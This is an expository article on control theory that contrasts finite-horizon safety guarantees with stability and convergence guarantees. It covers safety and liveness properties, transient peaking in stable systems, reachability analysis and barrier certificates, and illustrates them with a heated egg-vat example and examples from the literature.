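# Finite-Horizon Guarantees and Limiting-Behaviour Guarantees for Controlled Systems

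## What the two kinds of guarantee say

A closed-loop system consists of a physical process and a controller that measures it and acts on it, such as a room with its thermostat or an aircraft with its autopilot. Engineers treat the two as one system because each responds to the other. Before relying on such a system, they usually want a guarantee, which is a claim about its behaviour that they can prove or at least support with evidence. A finite-horizon guarantee covers the system's behaviour up to a stated time, while a limiting guarantee covers its behaviour as time goes to infinity. Both can hold for the same system, and either can hold without the other.

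Suppose a controller in a food factory has to heat a vat of liquid egg to 60 °C and hold it there, and that at 70 °C the egg sets solid and the factory loses the batch. The state is a pair of numbers, the temperatures of the egg and the heating element, because a hot element keeps warming the egg after the controller cuts the power. We write x(t) for the state t minutes after someone switches the vat on. A trajectory is the sequence of states from a given start. The unsafe set U contains the harmful states, here every state with the egg at 70 °C or above. An equilibrium x\* is a state in which the system remains if nothing disturbs it, here the one with the egg at 60 °C. The function d(t) is the distance between x(t) and x\*, in degrees.

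### Claims up to a stated time

Let X₀ be the set of possible starting states and T the end of the period of interest. Finite-horizon safety is then the claim:

for every start in X₀ and every t from 0 to T, x(t) is not in U.

When a system is partly random, engineers often settle for a probabilistic guarantee, P(x(t) is outside U for every t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − p. The exit probability, which is the chance that the trajectory leaves the safe region by time T, is then at most p.

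The reachable set R(T) contains every state that the system can occupy by time T, given its possible starts and any disturbances, such as cold egg that a worker adds to the vat. Without disturbances,

R(T) = { x(t) : x(0) in X₀, 0 ≤ t ≤ T }.

Finite-horizon safety holds exactly when R(T) and U have no state in common. The controller's settings are a poor guide to R(T), as an example from Hespanha's *Lecture #6 Reachability* shows. A tank drains at 1 unit of depth per unit of time, and a running pump adds 3. The controller signals the pump to start when the level falls to 1 and to stop when it rises to 2, but each signal takes half a unit of time to take effect. The level therefore drops to 0.5 before the pump starts and rises to 3 before it stops. A tank 2.5 units deep would overflow, even though no setting in the controller exceeds 2.

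A set S is invariant if, whenever x(0) is in S, x(t) is in S for every t ≥ 0. Hespanha shows that the initial states from which a given system stays out of U forever form the largest invariant set outside U. This set can be much smaller than the safe region. A vat with the egg at 66 °C and the element at 150 °C is still outside U, but if the stored heat is enough to carry the egg past 70 °C, the state belongs to no invariant set that avoids U.

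### Claims about the limit

The basic notions of stability go back to the doctoral thesis that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defended in 1892. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable when trajectories that start near enough to it stay as near as anyone cares to ask:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that d(0) < δ implies d(t) < ε for every t ≥ 0.

Nothing here requires the trajectory to arrive at x\*. It may hover nearby for ever. Attraction is the condition about arrival:

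there is a δₐ > 0 such that d(0) < δₐ implies d(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

An equilibrium with both properties, stability and convergence, is asymptotically stable. Convergence does not imply stability, because mathematicians have constructed systems in which every trajectory that starts near the equilibrium converges to it, yet some first make a detour whose size does not shrink as the starting point moves closer. Stability bounds what LaValle (2020), in *Asymptotic stability*, calls the "wiggling room" of the trajectory.

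Neither condition fixes a time. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (Bingöl, 2026), a review of stability notions, therefore classes asymptotic stability as a qualitative guarantee, with no rate of convergence or settling time. The size of the radius δ is also unspecified. With ε set to 10 degrees, Lyapunov stability guarantees that the egg in the vat never reaches 70 °C if it starts close enough to x\*. But "close enough" might mean within a fiftieth of a degree, so the guarantee might not cover an egg that arrives from the cold store at 5 °C.

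Exponential stability adds a rate. It requires constants M ≥ 1 and b > 0 such that, for all starts within some radius of x\*,

d(t) ≤ M · exp(−bt) · d(0) for every t ≥ 0.

The constant b sets the rate of decay, and M limits the overshoot. Suppose M = 4, b = 0.1 per minute, and the vat starts 5 degrees from equilibrium. The bound begins at 20 degrees, falls below 10 after about seven minutes and below 1 after thirty. The engineer knows a time by which the vat will have settled, but cannot rule out a ruined batch in the first seven minutes, because stable systems can move very far from equilibrium before they settle. With M = 1.5 the bound never exceeds 7.5 degrees, so the egg is guaranteed to stay liquid throughout. Guaranteeing this requires a value for M, which the statement "the vat is exponentially stable" does not give.

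Random disturbances may prevent a system from settling at any point, but the probability distribution of its state can still settle. A stationary distribution π is a probability distribution over states that the random dynamics leave unchanged. If x(0) has distribution π, so does x(t) at every later t. For a system with finitely many states that moves in steps, with a table P of transition probabilities, the condition is πP = π. Suppose that each minute a vat in its normal band drifts above 65 °C with probability 0.01, and a vat above 65 °C returns with probability 0.5. The only π that satisfies the equation puts about 2% of the probability on the state above 65 °C. The corresponding limiting guarantee is that the distribution of x(t) approaches π from any start, so that long after switching on, the chance that the vat is above 65 °C at a given minute is close to 2%.

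### Comparing the quantifiers

Convergence means that for every ε > 0 there is a time τ such that d(t) < ε for every t ≥ τ, but the definition does not specify the value of τ. Finite-horizon safety specifies a time T and imposes a condition on every moment before it.

Convergence therefore puts no constraint on any finite stretch of a trajectory. Replacing the first hour of a convergent trajectory with any other hour, even one in which the egg reaches 90 °C, leaves it convergent. If the old trajectory stayed within ε of its limit from time τ onward, the new one does so from τ or from the end of the hour, whichever comes later. The real vat may be incapable of the substituted hour, but that follows from the vat's physics, not from the convergence claim.

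The bad stretch can also come late. A faulty controller might hold the egg at 60 °C for any length of time, let it spike once to 75 °C, then hold it at 60 °C for ever. Every possible run satisfies the claim "from some time on, always below 70 °C", even if the spike never comes. But no single deadline works for all the runs, so an operator who has seen no spike in a thousand hours can't rule one out in the next hour.

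An all-time guarantee is the claim that x(t) is outside U for every t ≥ 0. Like a limiting guarantee, it has no end date, but unlike a limiting guarantee, it can be refuted by a finite log. If the egg reaches 70 °C at minute 412, the log up to that minute refutes the claim, whatever happens afterwards. No finite log can confirm it, because the trajectory continues after the log ends. The three claims compare as follows for a single trajectory.

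| Claim | In symbols | Can a finite log refute it? | Can a finite log confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon safety | for all t ≤ T: x(t) not in U | yes | yes, at time T |
| All-time safety | for all t ≥ 0: x(t) not in U | yes | no |
| Convergence | for all ε > 0 there is a τ such that for all t ≥ τ: d(t) < ε | no | no |

All-time safety amounts to finite-horizon safety for every T at once. A proof for T = 60 minutes leaves minute 61 open.

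Adding a deadline to a convergence claim makes it a different kind of guarantee. No temperature log can contradict "The egg will settle within one degree of its target", because the egg could still settle later. A single reading outside that range between minutes 30 and 60 would contradict "The egg will be within one degree at every moment from minute 30 to minute 60". In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observed more generally that, for computer systems that must respond to requests, requiring a response within a certain time has many characteristics of a property that forbids something, while requiring a response "eventually" is a different kind of property.

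### Safety and liveness properties

Computer scientists call these two kinds of guarantee safety and liveness properties. A safety property holds if some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property holds if some good thing eventually does. Leslie Lamport described both in 1977. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definition of liveness, along with one of safety. It models an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences.

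A property P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P. The violation therefore occurs at an identifiable point. A property P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P. Examples include program termination and the requirement that every request for service eventually gets an answer. Finite observation can always reveal a violation of a safety property but never of a liveness property. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) state this test in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*.

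Hespanha extends the definitions to continuous signals and lists convergence to zero among the liveness properties. Finite-horizon safety and all-time safety are both safety properties. Two of his other examples are easy to misjudge. "The temperature stays bounded", with no bound specified, is a liveness property because any finite log is compatible with some bound above its peak. The second example, restated for the vat, is that the egg always stays at least some fixed but unspecified margin below 70 °C. This is not a safety property, because an egg that creeps toward 70 °C without ever reaching it has a positive margin in every finite log but no fixed margin over the whole trajectory. If the margin is specified, say as two degrees, the claim becomes a safety property.

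Many useful requirements mix the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every execution except those in S but outside P. The intersection of S and L is then exactly P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose that some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then lie in S but outside P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S. For the requirement "the egg converges to 60 °C without ever reaching 70 °C", S is "never reaches 70 °C" and L is "converges to 60 °C, or reaches 70 °C at some point". L can include executions that reach 70 °C because S excludes them.

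The two halves also require different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariance argument, which shows that each step preserves some condition. A liveness proof uses a quantity that cannot decrease forever. The corresponding tools in control theory are barrier functions for safety and, for liveness, Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities that decrease along every trajectory.

Two liveness properties can each be compatible with any log and still be impossible to satisfy together. "The egg settles at 60 °C" and "the egg settles at 62 °C" are an example, since no trajectory satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider report in a footnote that the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness for this reason. They kept it because any stricter definition seemed to unduly restrict what may count as a good thing.

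### Stability compares trajectories

Convergence is a property of a single trajectory, whereas Lyapunov stability is a property of the whole family of solutions, because the same δ must work for every initial state within that distance. Hespanha calls stability an ensemble property and observes that it cannot be determined by inspecting solutions one at a time.

A test that examines trajectories one at a time cannot determine whether an equilibrium is stable. In the system dx/dt = x, every trajectory that starts away from zero runs off to infinity, so the equilibrium at zero is unstable. For any such trajectory, starting at distance r from zero, we can construct a second system that pushes the state inward at distances up to r/2 and matches the first system at distances of r and more. Zero is a stable equilibrium of the second system, which still contains the original trajectory unchanged.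 Every trajectory of the unstable system is therefore also a trajectory of some stable system.

Requirements of this sort are called hyperproperties. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the name for properties of sets of executions, mainly to express security policies that no condition on single executions can capture. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), robustness is also a hyperproperty, because judging it means relating several executions. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives the example of a robot on a grid. One recorded route is enough to show that the robot reached its goal, but showing that it took the shortest route requires a comparison with the other routes. Similarly, a log of one successful heating run is evidence about that run, but to learn whether the vat is stable, an engineer must vary the starting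 conditions or reason from a model.

### Two meanings of "finite-time stability"

Two unrelated properties share this name, and Bingöl sets them side by side. Kamenkov in 1953 and Dorato in 1961 meant a bound over a fixed window. In the simplest case one chooses c₁ < c₂ and a time T, and requires that

d(0)² ≤ c₁ implies d(t)² < c₂ for every t from 0 to T.

The general version weights the components of the state, and d may measure distance from any reference point, which need not be an equilibrium. The system need not converge and may even be unstable. If deviations grow by 10% a minute, continuously compounded, a vat that starts within 1 degree of its target is within 2.72 degrees after ten minutes, so it meets the bound with c₁ = 1, c₂ = 25 and T = 10. After twenty-four minutes it may be 11 degrees off, which is enough to set the egg. According to *Practical Stability and Lyapunov Functions*,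 LaSalle and Lefschetz had pointed out that a mathematically stable system can perform unacceptably and that an unstable one can perform acceptably, such as an aircraft that oscillates around an unstable path and still flies well enough. Weiss and Infante then developed the windowed notion for problems that include keeping the temperature of a chemical process within set limits.

Bhat and Bernstein gave "finite-time stability" its other meaning in *Finite-time stability of continuous autonomous systems* (2000). In their definition, the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, and every trajectory that starts nearby reaches it exactly in a finite settling time and stays there. This is stronger than asymptotic stability. For example, if the distance d shrinks at a rate of √d degrees per minute, it reaches zero after 2√d(0) minutes, which is 4 minutes from a start 4 degrees away and 20 minutes from a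 start 100 degrees away. The settling time depends on the starting point, and the definition doesn't specify a limit on how far the trajectory can stray before it settles.

"Finite-time stable" can mean either a finite-horizon guarantee or a convergence guarantee with an arrival time, so a reader who finds the term in a safety argument has to check which one the author proved. Bingöl avoids the ambiguity by calling the finite-horizon guarantee "short-time stability".

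### Irreversible harm

The word "irremediable" in Alpern and Schneider's definition refers to the claim, and the claim can be beyond repair when the world is not. If a rule forbids the egg to exceed 65 °C and it touches 66 °C for a moment, the rule is broken for good, though the egg may be perfectly sound. Irreversible harm is a fact about the system itself. It is entry into a set H, inside the unsafe set, from which there is no return:

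if x(0) is in H, then x(t) is in H for every t ≥ 0, whatever the controller does.

H is thus an invariant set of the worst sort, one that stays invariant under every possible action. (In the theory of learning agents such a set of bad states is a trap.)

The description of the vat so far omits whether the egg has set, so by this definition it contains no irreversible harm, since the egg's temperature can rise to 75 °C and return to 60 °C. The state needs a third component, equal to 0 while the egg is liquid and 1 once it has set. No action of the heater changes a 1 back to a 0, so the states with a 1 form the set H. A proof that the temperature converges to 60 °C holds whether the egg is liquid or solid.

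However, if a proof shows that the full state converges to "60 °C, element steady, egg liquid", then the trajectory never entered H, because it could not have left again. When harm is permanent and the model records it, convergence to an undamaged state implies safety at every earlier moment. Such a result can hold only for starting states from which the egg survives, so proving it requires first finding those states, which is again the problem of finding the largest invariant set.

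## Calculations: stable systems that first move far from equilibrium

A stable vat can still ruin a batch when the constant M in the bound M · exp(−bt) · d(0) is large. For a linear system, an engineer can calculate how far the state will move from equilibrium before it settles. *Liapunov and Riccati Equations for Practical Stability*, by Hinrichsen, Plischke and Pritchard, gives a two-variable example that fits the vat well.

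### A vat with a hot element

Let x₁ be the egg's temperature above 60 °C, in degrees, and x₂ the excess temperature of the heating element, in units of 50 degrees. Time runs in units of ten minutes. The closed-loop system is

dx₁/dt = −0.6·x₁ + c·x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

Its matrix A has rows (−0.6, c) and (0, −1). Each excess decays on its own, the element's faster than the egg's. The constant c measures how strongly an overheated element warms the egg.

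Suppose the egg starts exactly on target while the element is 50 degrees too hot, so that the start is (0, 1). The equation for the element gives x₂(t) = exp(−t). Multiplying the egg's equation by exp(0.6t) turns it into

d/dt [x₁ · exp(0.6t)] = c · exp(−0.4t),

and integrating from x₁(0) = 0 gives

x₁(t) = 2.5c · (exp(−0.6t) − exp(−t)).

Both exponentials tend to zero, so the egg returns to 60 °C whatever the value of c. But x₁ first rises until its derivative is zero, which happens when exp(0.4t) = 1/0.6, at t ≈ 1.28. Its maximum is about 0.46c.

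With c = 8, the egg's temperature peaks at 63.7 °C after thirteen minutes, and the egg does not set. With c = 24, the temperature peaks at 71.2 °C and stays above 70 °C from about minute 8 to minute 20, so the egg sets, although its temperature still converges exponentially to 60 °C.

### Why eigenvalues do not show the excursion

By the standard test, a linear system is exponentially stable if every eigenvalue of its matrix A has a negative real part. An eigenvector of A is a direction along which the state moves without turning, and its eigenvalue is the rate of growth in that direction, negative if the state shrinks. The vat's eigenvalues are −0.6 and −1 for every c, so it passes the test even for values of c at which it ruins the egg.

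The eigenvectors do depend on c. They are (1, 0) and (−2.5c, 1), and with c = 24 they lie within one degree of arc of the same line. In terms of these eigenvectors, the start is

(0, 1) = (60, 0) + (−60, 1).

The starting state is the sum of two long vectors, (−60, 1) and (60, 0), that almost cancel. Both shrink from the start, but the first shrinks at rate 1 and the second only at rate 0.6. They soon stop cancelling, and the remainder is the egg's rise in temperature.

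A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from equilibrium is then the sum of the squared components along the eigenvectors, so the distance shrinks if every component does. A stable system can therefore move much farther from equilibrium before returning only if its matrix is non-normal, with eigenvectors far from perpendicular.

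Halikias, Papageorgiou and Karcanias (2010), in *Non-overshooting stabilization via state and output feedback*, give an exact test for ruling out excursions. The distance from equilibrium falls at every moment, from every start, exactly when all the eigenvalues of A + Aᵀ are negative, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. For the vat, this means c² < 2.4, or c below about 1.55. The egg still survives a start at (0, 1) for c up to about 21.5.

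This test's result depends on the units. If we measured the element's excess in plain degrees, c = 24 would become 0.48 and the vat would pass. The state would start 50 degrees from equilibrium and only get closer, yet the egg would still reach 71.2 °C. Halikias and colleagues therefore insist that the state variables be physical quantities in a fixed coordinate system. An amplification factor is informative only if equal distances in different directions represent comparable disturbances, whereas whether the egg passes 70 °C does not depend on the units.

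### A lower bound on the peak

Let M₀ be the largest factor by which the distance from equilibrium can grow, over all starting points and times. Hinrichsen and colleagues calculate M₀ = 3.76 for c = 8 and 11.2 for c = 24. M₀ is the smallest M that works with b = 0. A faster claimed rate of decay requires a larger M. With b = 0.6 and c = 24, M has to be about 60.

The Kreiss matrix theorem bounds M₀ without solving for the trajectories. Write ‖B‖ for the largest factor by which a matrix B stretches a vector, I for the identity matrix, and a for the real part of a complex number s. Define

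K = the supremum of a · ‖(sI − A)⁻¹‖ over all s with a > 0.

For a stable system with n variables, the theorem states that

K ≤ M₀ ≤ e · n · K, where e ≈ 2.718.

For the vat with c = 24, K is about 7.7, so M₀ must lie between 7.7 and 42. In a four-variable example from Hinrichsen and colleagues, K is 1.43 and M₀ is 2.51. The lower bound is the useful one for a safety argument because it guarantees that some starting state produces an excursion at least that large.

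K also measures how fragile the stability is. The quantity 1/‖(sI − A)⁻¹‖ is the size of the smallest change to A that makes s an eigenvalue, so K is large when a small error in the matrix could produce a fast-growing mode. In the vat with c = 24, if the 0 in the matrix were really 0.1, because a warm egg made the controller heat the element slightly more, one eigenvalue would move from −0.6 to about +0.76. Any value above 0.025 would make this vat unstable. A large K therefore makes the limiting guarantee doubtful too, unless the engineer knows the matrix very precisely.

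### Fluid flows

Hinrichsen and colleagues chose c by hand, but large excursions also occur in systems not designed to produce them. In *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (1993), Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues calculated how small disturbances grow in two smooth flows between parallel plates. In Couette flow the plates slide past each other, and in Poiseuille flow the fluid moves between stationary plates. The Reynolds number Re rises with the flow's speed and falls with the fluid's viscosity.

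Eigenvalue analysis predicts that Couette flow is stable at every Reynolds number and that Poiseuille flow is stable up to 5,772. In laboratories, however, Couette flow becomes turbulent, and Poiseuille flow does so far below 5,772. The table gives the formulas of Trefethen and colleagues for the largest possible amplification, with their values at the Reynolds numbers where turbulence begins in experiments.

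| | Couette | Poiseuille |
|---|---|---|
| Instability predicted from eigenvalues | never | Re = 5,772 |
| Turbulence observed from about | Re = 350 | Re = 1,000 |
| Growth of an initial disturbance | Re/29.1, or 12-fold | Re/71.5, or 14-fold |
| Response to sustained forcing | (Re/8.12)², or about 1,900-fold | (Re/17.4)², or about 3,300-fold |

The paper's headline figure, an amplification of order 100,000, is for sustained forcing at higher Reynolds numbers (Re). For Poiseuille flow at Re = 5,000, which is still stable according to eigenvalue analysis, the formula gives about 83,000. A single initial disturbance at the same Re grows only 70-fold.

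The disturbance grows because a weak vortex aligned with the flow carries fast fluid into slow regions and slow fluid into fast ones, forming long streaks of much greater amplitude than the vortex. Viscosity eventually damps the streaks. As Re increases, the excursion becomes larger, and the time to its peak grows in proportion to Re.

The equations of these flows are also very sensitive to small changes. At Re = 5,000, about 90% of random changes of size 0.001 to a 20-mode reduction of the Poiseuille equations made them unstable. By contrast, the linear equations for a fluid heated from below are normal, and predictions from their eigenvalues match experiments. Trefethen (1999) extended the analysis to flow in round pipes.

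### Thin regions of attraction

Growth of 12-fold is not enough to turn a small disturbance into turbulence, and in the linear equations the disturbance always dies away eventually. Trefethen and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear part of the equations completes the transition to turbulence. They illustrate this with a two-variable model. Its linear part amplifies a disturbance by a factor of up to about Re/4, and its nonlinear part only rotates the state, adding no energy.

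A disturbance of size ε grows to a size of order Re · ε, but by then it points in a direction in which it no longer grows. Meanwhile the nonlinear term, which is quadratic and acts for a time of order Re, rotates an amount of order Re · (Re · ε)² = Re³ · ε² back to the growing direction. If this amount exceeds ε, the cycle can repeat with a larger disturbance each time, so the critical size of ε is of order Re⁻³. In the computed solutions, the critical size is 0.000422 at Re = 25 and falls about eightfold with each doubling of Re. Trefethen and colleagues conjecture that real shear flows become turbulent in a similar way.

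In such a system the equilibrium is stable, but its region of attraction, the set of starts from which the state converges to it, is very thin. Hinrichsen and colleagues produce the same effect by adding a single term, x₁², to their example:

dx₁/dt = x₁(x₁ − 0.6) + c·x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

Near the origin x₁² is negligible, so the eigenvalues there are still −0.6 and −1 and the origin is still exponentially stable. But the system now has an unstable equilibrium at (0.6, 0), and with x₂ = 0 any x₁ above 0.6 grows without bound.

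The linear system converges from every start. For the nonlinear system, an exact solution with x₁(0) = 0 shows that the trajectory converges only if x₂(0) is below about 0.77/c, which is 0.096 for c = 8 and 0.032 for c = 24. At this critical value, the peak would be only 0.36 under the linear equations, but the x₁² term pushes the state up to 0.6. In the nonlinear system, the excursion therefore prevents convergence from most starts with a hot element.

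### Faster feedback and larger peaks

A designer who wants a system to settle sooner might choose feedback that makes the eigenvalues more negative. This can make the system first move further from equilibrium, an effect known as peaking. Consider a cart with position y₁ and velocity y₂, both zero at the target, and a controller that sets the acceleration to −σ²·y₁ − 2σ·y₂. Both eigenvalues are then −σ. If the cart starts at rest one unit from the target, its velocity is −σ²t · exp(−σt), which reaches a magnitude of σ/e at time 1/σ. Making σ ten times larger makes the peak speed ten times higher, because the cart covers the same distance in a tenth of the time.

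Weak feedback, by contrast, brakes the cart so gently that it rolls a long way from the target. If the cart starts at the target with a velocity of 1, its position is t · exp(−σt), which peaks at 1/(eσ).

| σ | Peak speed after a unit displacement | Peak displacement after a unit velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 37 | 0.0037 |

Polyak and Smirnov, in *Large deviations in continuous-time linear single-input control systems*, trace the general result for fast feedback to a 1987 theorem by Izmailov. The theorem applies to controllable linear systems with n variables and one input. If the feedback gives every eigenvalue a real part of −σ or less, then from some starting point at distance 1 from equilibrium, the system reaches a distance of at least γ · σⁿ⁻¹ by time 1/σ, where γ > 0 does not depend on the feedback. With three variables,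 a tenfold increase in σ raises this lower bound a hundredfold. Polyak and Smirnov prove a corresponding lower bound for slow feedback on a chain of variables, each the derivative of the one before. Sepulchre (2000), in *Slow peaking and low-gain designs for global stabilization of nonlinear systems*, warns that gentler control does not always enlarge the region of attraction, because slow feedback can also move the system far from equilibrium.

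An intermediate speed can avoid the problem. For the cart, Polyak and Smirnov recommend the feedback with σ = 1, which keeps the distance from the target state from ever exceeding its starting value. Peaks are harder to avoid in longer chains. If the controller can change only the rate of acceleration, a cart already moving away will move further before the feedback takes effect, whatever the feedback's settings. Polyak and Smirnov first conjectured that the smallest unavoidable peak nearly doubles with each added variable and reaches a factor of about 97 for ten variables. They then found numerical counterexamples with smaller peaks and left the true size as an open problem.

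Designers can also limit M directly. Hinrichsen and colleagues do this with extra feedback that switches off after an initial period. Halikias and colleagues show that if a controller that measures only the system's outputs can remove the growth entirely, one without internal memory can too.

These calculations show that stable systems can make large excursions, and how large the excursions are for a given matrix. They do not estimate how many working controllers have such matrices. Evidence on that has to come from tests of real designs and investigations of accidents such as the crash of the X-15 research aircraft.

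### How a peak can drive a system to infinity

In a cascade, one system feeds its output into another. Sussmann and Kokotovic (1989), in *Peaking and stabilization*, studied cascades in which a controllable linear system feeds a nonlinear one. They found that giving the linear part very negative eigenvalues is not always enough to stabilize the cascade, even if the nonlinear part converges from every initial state when its input is zero.

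Lobry and Sari (2008), in *The peaking phenomenon and singular perturbations*, work through one of their examples. The linear part is the cart above, and its velocity affects a further variable x:

dx/dt = −(1 + y₂) · x³/2.

With the cart at rest, dx/dt = −x³/2 and x converges to zero from any start. But a cart on the positive side of the target must have a negative velocity to return. While y₂ is below −1, the factor (1 + y₂) is negative and x grows.

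To see how far x grows, let w = 1/x². Then dw/dt = 1 + y₂. Since y₂ is the derivative of y₁, integration gives

w(t) = 1/x(0)² + t + y₁(t) − y₁(0).

If w reaches zero, x is infinite. Fast feedback brings y₁ close to zero while t is still small, so w falls to about 1/x(0)² − y₁(0). If x(0)² · y₁(0) > 1, this value is negative, so w must have passed through zero before reaching it.

Suppose x starts at 1 and the cart starts at rest at y₁ = 2. With σ = 1, the velocity never falls below −0.74, so x decreases throughout and converges. With σ = 10, x becomes infinite at about t = 0.2, and with σ = 100, at about t = 0.017. In each case the cart by itself converges as designed, and it converges sooner when σ is larger.

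The damage depends on how steeply the nonlinear part grows. If x replaces x³/2, Lobry and Sari's solution shows that x always converges in the end. With σ = 100 and the same start, x first rises from 1 to about 6.8, which might still cross a damage threshold. Sussmann and Kokotovic (1991), in *The peaking phenomenon and the global stabilization of nonlinear systems*, show more generally that sufficiently slow growth in the nonlinear part can reduce the destabilizing effect of the peak.

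Fast feedback does no harm if it causes no peaking. In another example from Lobry and Sari, a single variable y decays as dy/dt = −σy, so it cannot overshoot, and feeds the equation dx/dt = −x + x²y. The state converges exactly when x(0) · y(0) < 1 + σ, so here faster feedback, meaning a larger σ, enlarges the region of attraction.

### Convergence without stability

If a system converges but is not stable, a trajectory that starts very close to equilibrium can still move far away before returning. *The strong stability of the Perron-Frobenius semigroup and almost global attractivity* (2026) describes a planar system whose trajectories follow circles through the origin, tangent to the horizontal axis. Every trajectory converges to the origin except those that start on the positive half of that axis, which escape to infinity. A trajectory from a randomly chosen point in the plane therefore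 converges with probability 1. But a trajectory from (0.1, 0.001) follows a circle 10 units across before it returns, and one from (0.1, 0.0001) follows a circle 100 units across.

Vinograd constructed a system in 1957 in which there are no exceptions. Boisgérault (2022), in *Asymptotic Stability for Humans*, gives its equations:

dx₁/dt = [x₁²(x₂ − x₁) + x₂⁵] / D
dx₂/dt = x₂²(x₂ − 2x₁) / D

where D = (x₁² + x₂²) · (1 + (x₁² + x₂²)²). Every trajectory converges to the origin, which is the only equilibrium, yet the origin is not stable.

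Suppose the trajectory starts at (0, h), with h small and positive. While x₂ is greater than 2x₁, x₂ increases. Only the term x₂⁵ starts x₁ growing, and this term is tiny when x₂ is small. The trajectory therefore climbs close to the vertical axis, with dx₂/dt close to x₂, and turns back only when x₂ has reached about 0.8. A smaller h delays the climb without lowering its peak. From h = 0.000001, the trajectory takes about thirteen units of time to reach a height of 0.5, and it stays within about 0.02 of the origin until time ten.

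Boisgérault shows that asymptotic stability is equivalent to a stronger form of convergence, in which every starting point has a small ball around it whose points all converge together. In Vinograd's system, no ball around the origin converges in this way. However small the ball, at any late enough time T the trajectory that began in it at a height of about 0.5 · exp(−T) is roughly halfway up.

According to Mureşan, other planar examples of attraction without stability followed the first. *Converging outer approximations to global attractors using semidefinite programming* (2020) cites Vinograd's system and notes that an unstable attractor of this kind cannot have a Lyapunov function, since a Lyapunov function would imply stability. Its level sets, which can bound the excursions of a stable system, are therefore not available for such systems.

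## Proofs about reachable sets and invariant sets

A safety proof does not require stability, so even for Vinograd's system an engineer could prove that trajectories from a given region avoid some unsafe set U. Simulation can show that a system is unsafe by finding one trajectory that enters U, but even a thousand runs that avoid U leave infinitely many initial states and disturbances untested. Safety proofs therefore work with whole sets of states, because they have to cover every trajectory.

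### Forward and backward reachability

In forward reachability analysis, software computes the reachable set R(T) from the possible starting states X₀, one short interval at a time up to time T, and checks that no state the system can pass through is in U. Backward analysis starts from U and follows trajectories back in time to find every state from which the system can enter U within time T. The system is safe up to T if none of these states is in X₀.

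*Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2007) proves that the two methods agree when the only inputs are disturbances, for which a proof must assume the worst case. In one example, a point moves right at speed 1 while a disturbance pushes it up or down at any speed up to 1. The point starts in the square from 0 to 2 on both axes, and the unsafe rectangle runs from 2 to 4 horizontally and from 7 to 8 vertically. At time t, the point can be anywhere from t to t + 2 horizontally and from −t to t + 2 vertically. It cannot reach a height of 7 before t = 5, and by then it has passed the rectangle, so the system is safe for all time. If the rectangle extended down to 5, a point starting at the top left corner of the square could enter it at t = 3.

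If a controller chooses the input, the question becomes whether any choice avoids U. Suppose a crew can vary their boat's speed between 1 and 3 km/h but cannot stop or turn, and a kilometre of rapids begins 1.5 km downstream. At 3 km/h the boat is in the rapids from minute 30 to minute 50, and at 1 km/h from minute 90 to minute 150. Every choice of speed takes the boat through the rapids, but software that checks each minute separately finds no danger, because for any given minute the crew can choose a speed that keeps the boat out of the rapids at that minute.

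The correct calculation works backward and collects the starting states from which every choice of input leads into U at some time, which may depend on the input. Mitchell shows that forward analysis cannot identify these states, because it may count a state as unavoidable when different inputs reach it from different starting states.

### Over-approximation and accumulated error

Software can rarely compute a reachable set exactly, so it encloses the set in a simpler shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid. This over-approximation contains every state that the system can reach and usually some that it can't. If the over-approximation does not overlap U, neither does the reachable set, and the system is safe. If it does overlap U, the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system never reaches. To prove that the system is unsafe, an engineer has to find an actual trajectory that enters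 U.

The extra states accumulate because each step starts from the previous step's enclosure. Suppose the state circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, turning 45° a minute, and every minute the software encloses the result in an upright square. The smallest upright square that contains a square turned by 45° is 1.41 times as wide. After eight minutes the true set is back where it began, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide. After sixteen minutes it is 256 times as wide and may well overlap U. Shapes that turn with the state avoid this growth, but general-purpose shapes take more computing time.

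Rounding errors also grow or shrink with the dynamics. In the vat, the heating element's excess temperature decays as exp(−t), with t in units of ten minutes. Over an hour, an error in this temperature shrinks about 400-fold in a forward calculation and grows about 400-fold in a backward one. Mitchell found a more extreme case in an electronic circuit that halves the frequency of its input signal. Its states converge so fast that forward analysis works very well, but an error in a backward calculation could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ over a short simulation. Strong convergence can therefore make backward analysis fail, even though an engineer needs it when the controller has a choice.

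Convergence can also turn a finite calculation into an all-time guarantee. If every trajectory from X₀ avoids U up to time T and is back in X₀ at time T, the same proof applies to every later period of length T.

The number of variables is another limit. According to Mitchell, methods whose sets move with the trajectories had handled systems with hundreds of variables by 2007, while methods that divide the state space into a fixed grid had not handled many more than four. Researchers have since written reachability software for neural-network controllers.

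### Barrier functions

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, prove safety without computing reachable sets. Their method requires a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

B(x) > 0 for every x in U,
B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀,
dB/dt ≤ 0 in every state and under every possible disturbance.

Here dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. Along any trajectory from X₀, B starts at zero or below and never increases, so it never becomes positive. The trajectory therefore never enters U, however long it runs.

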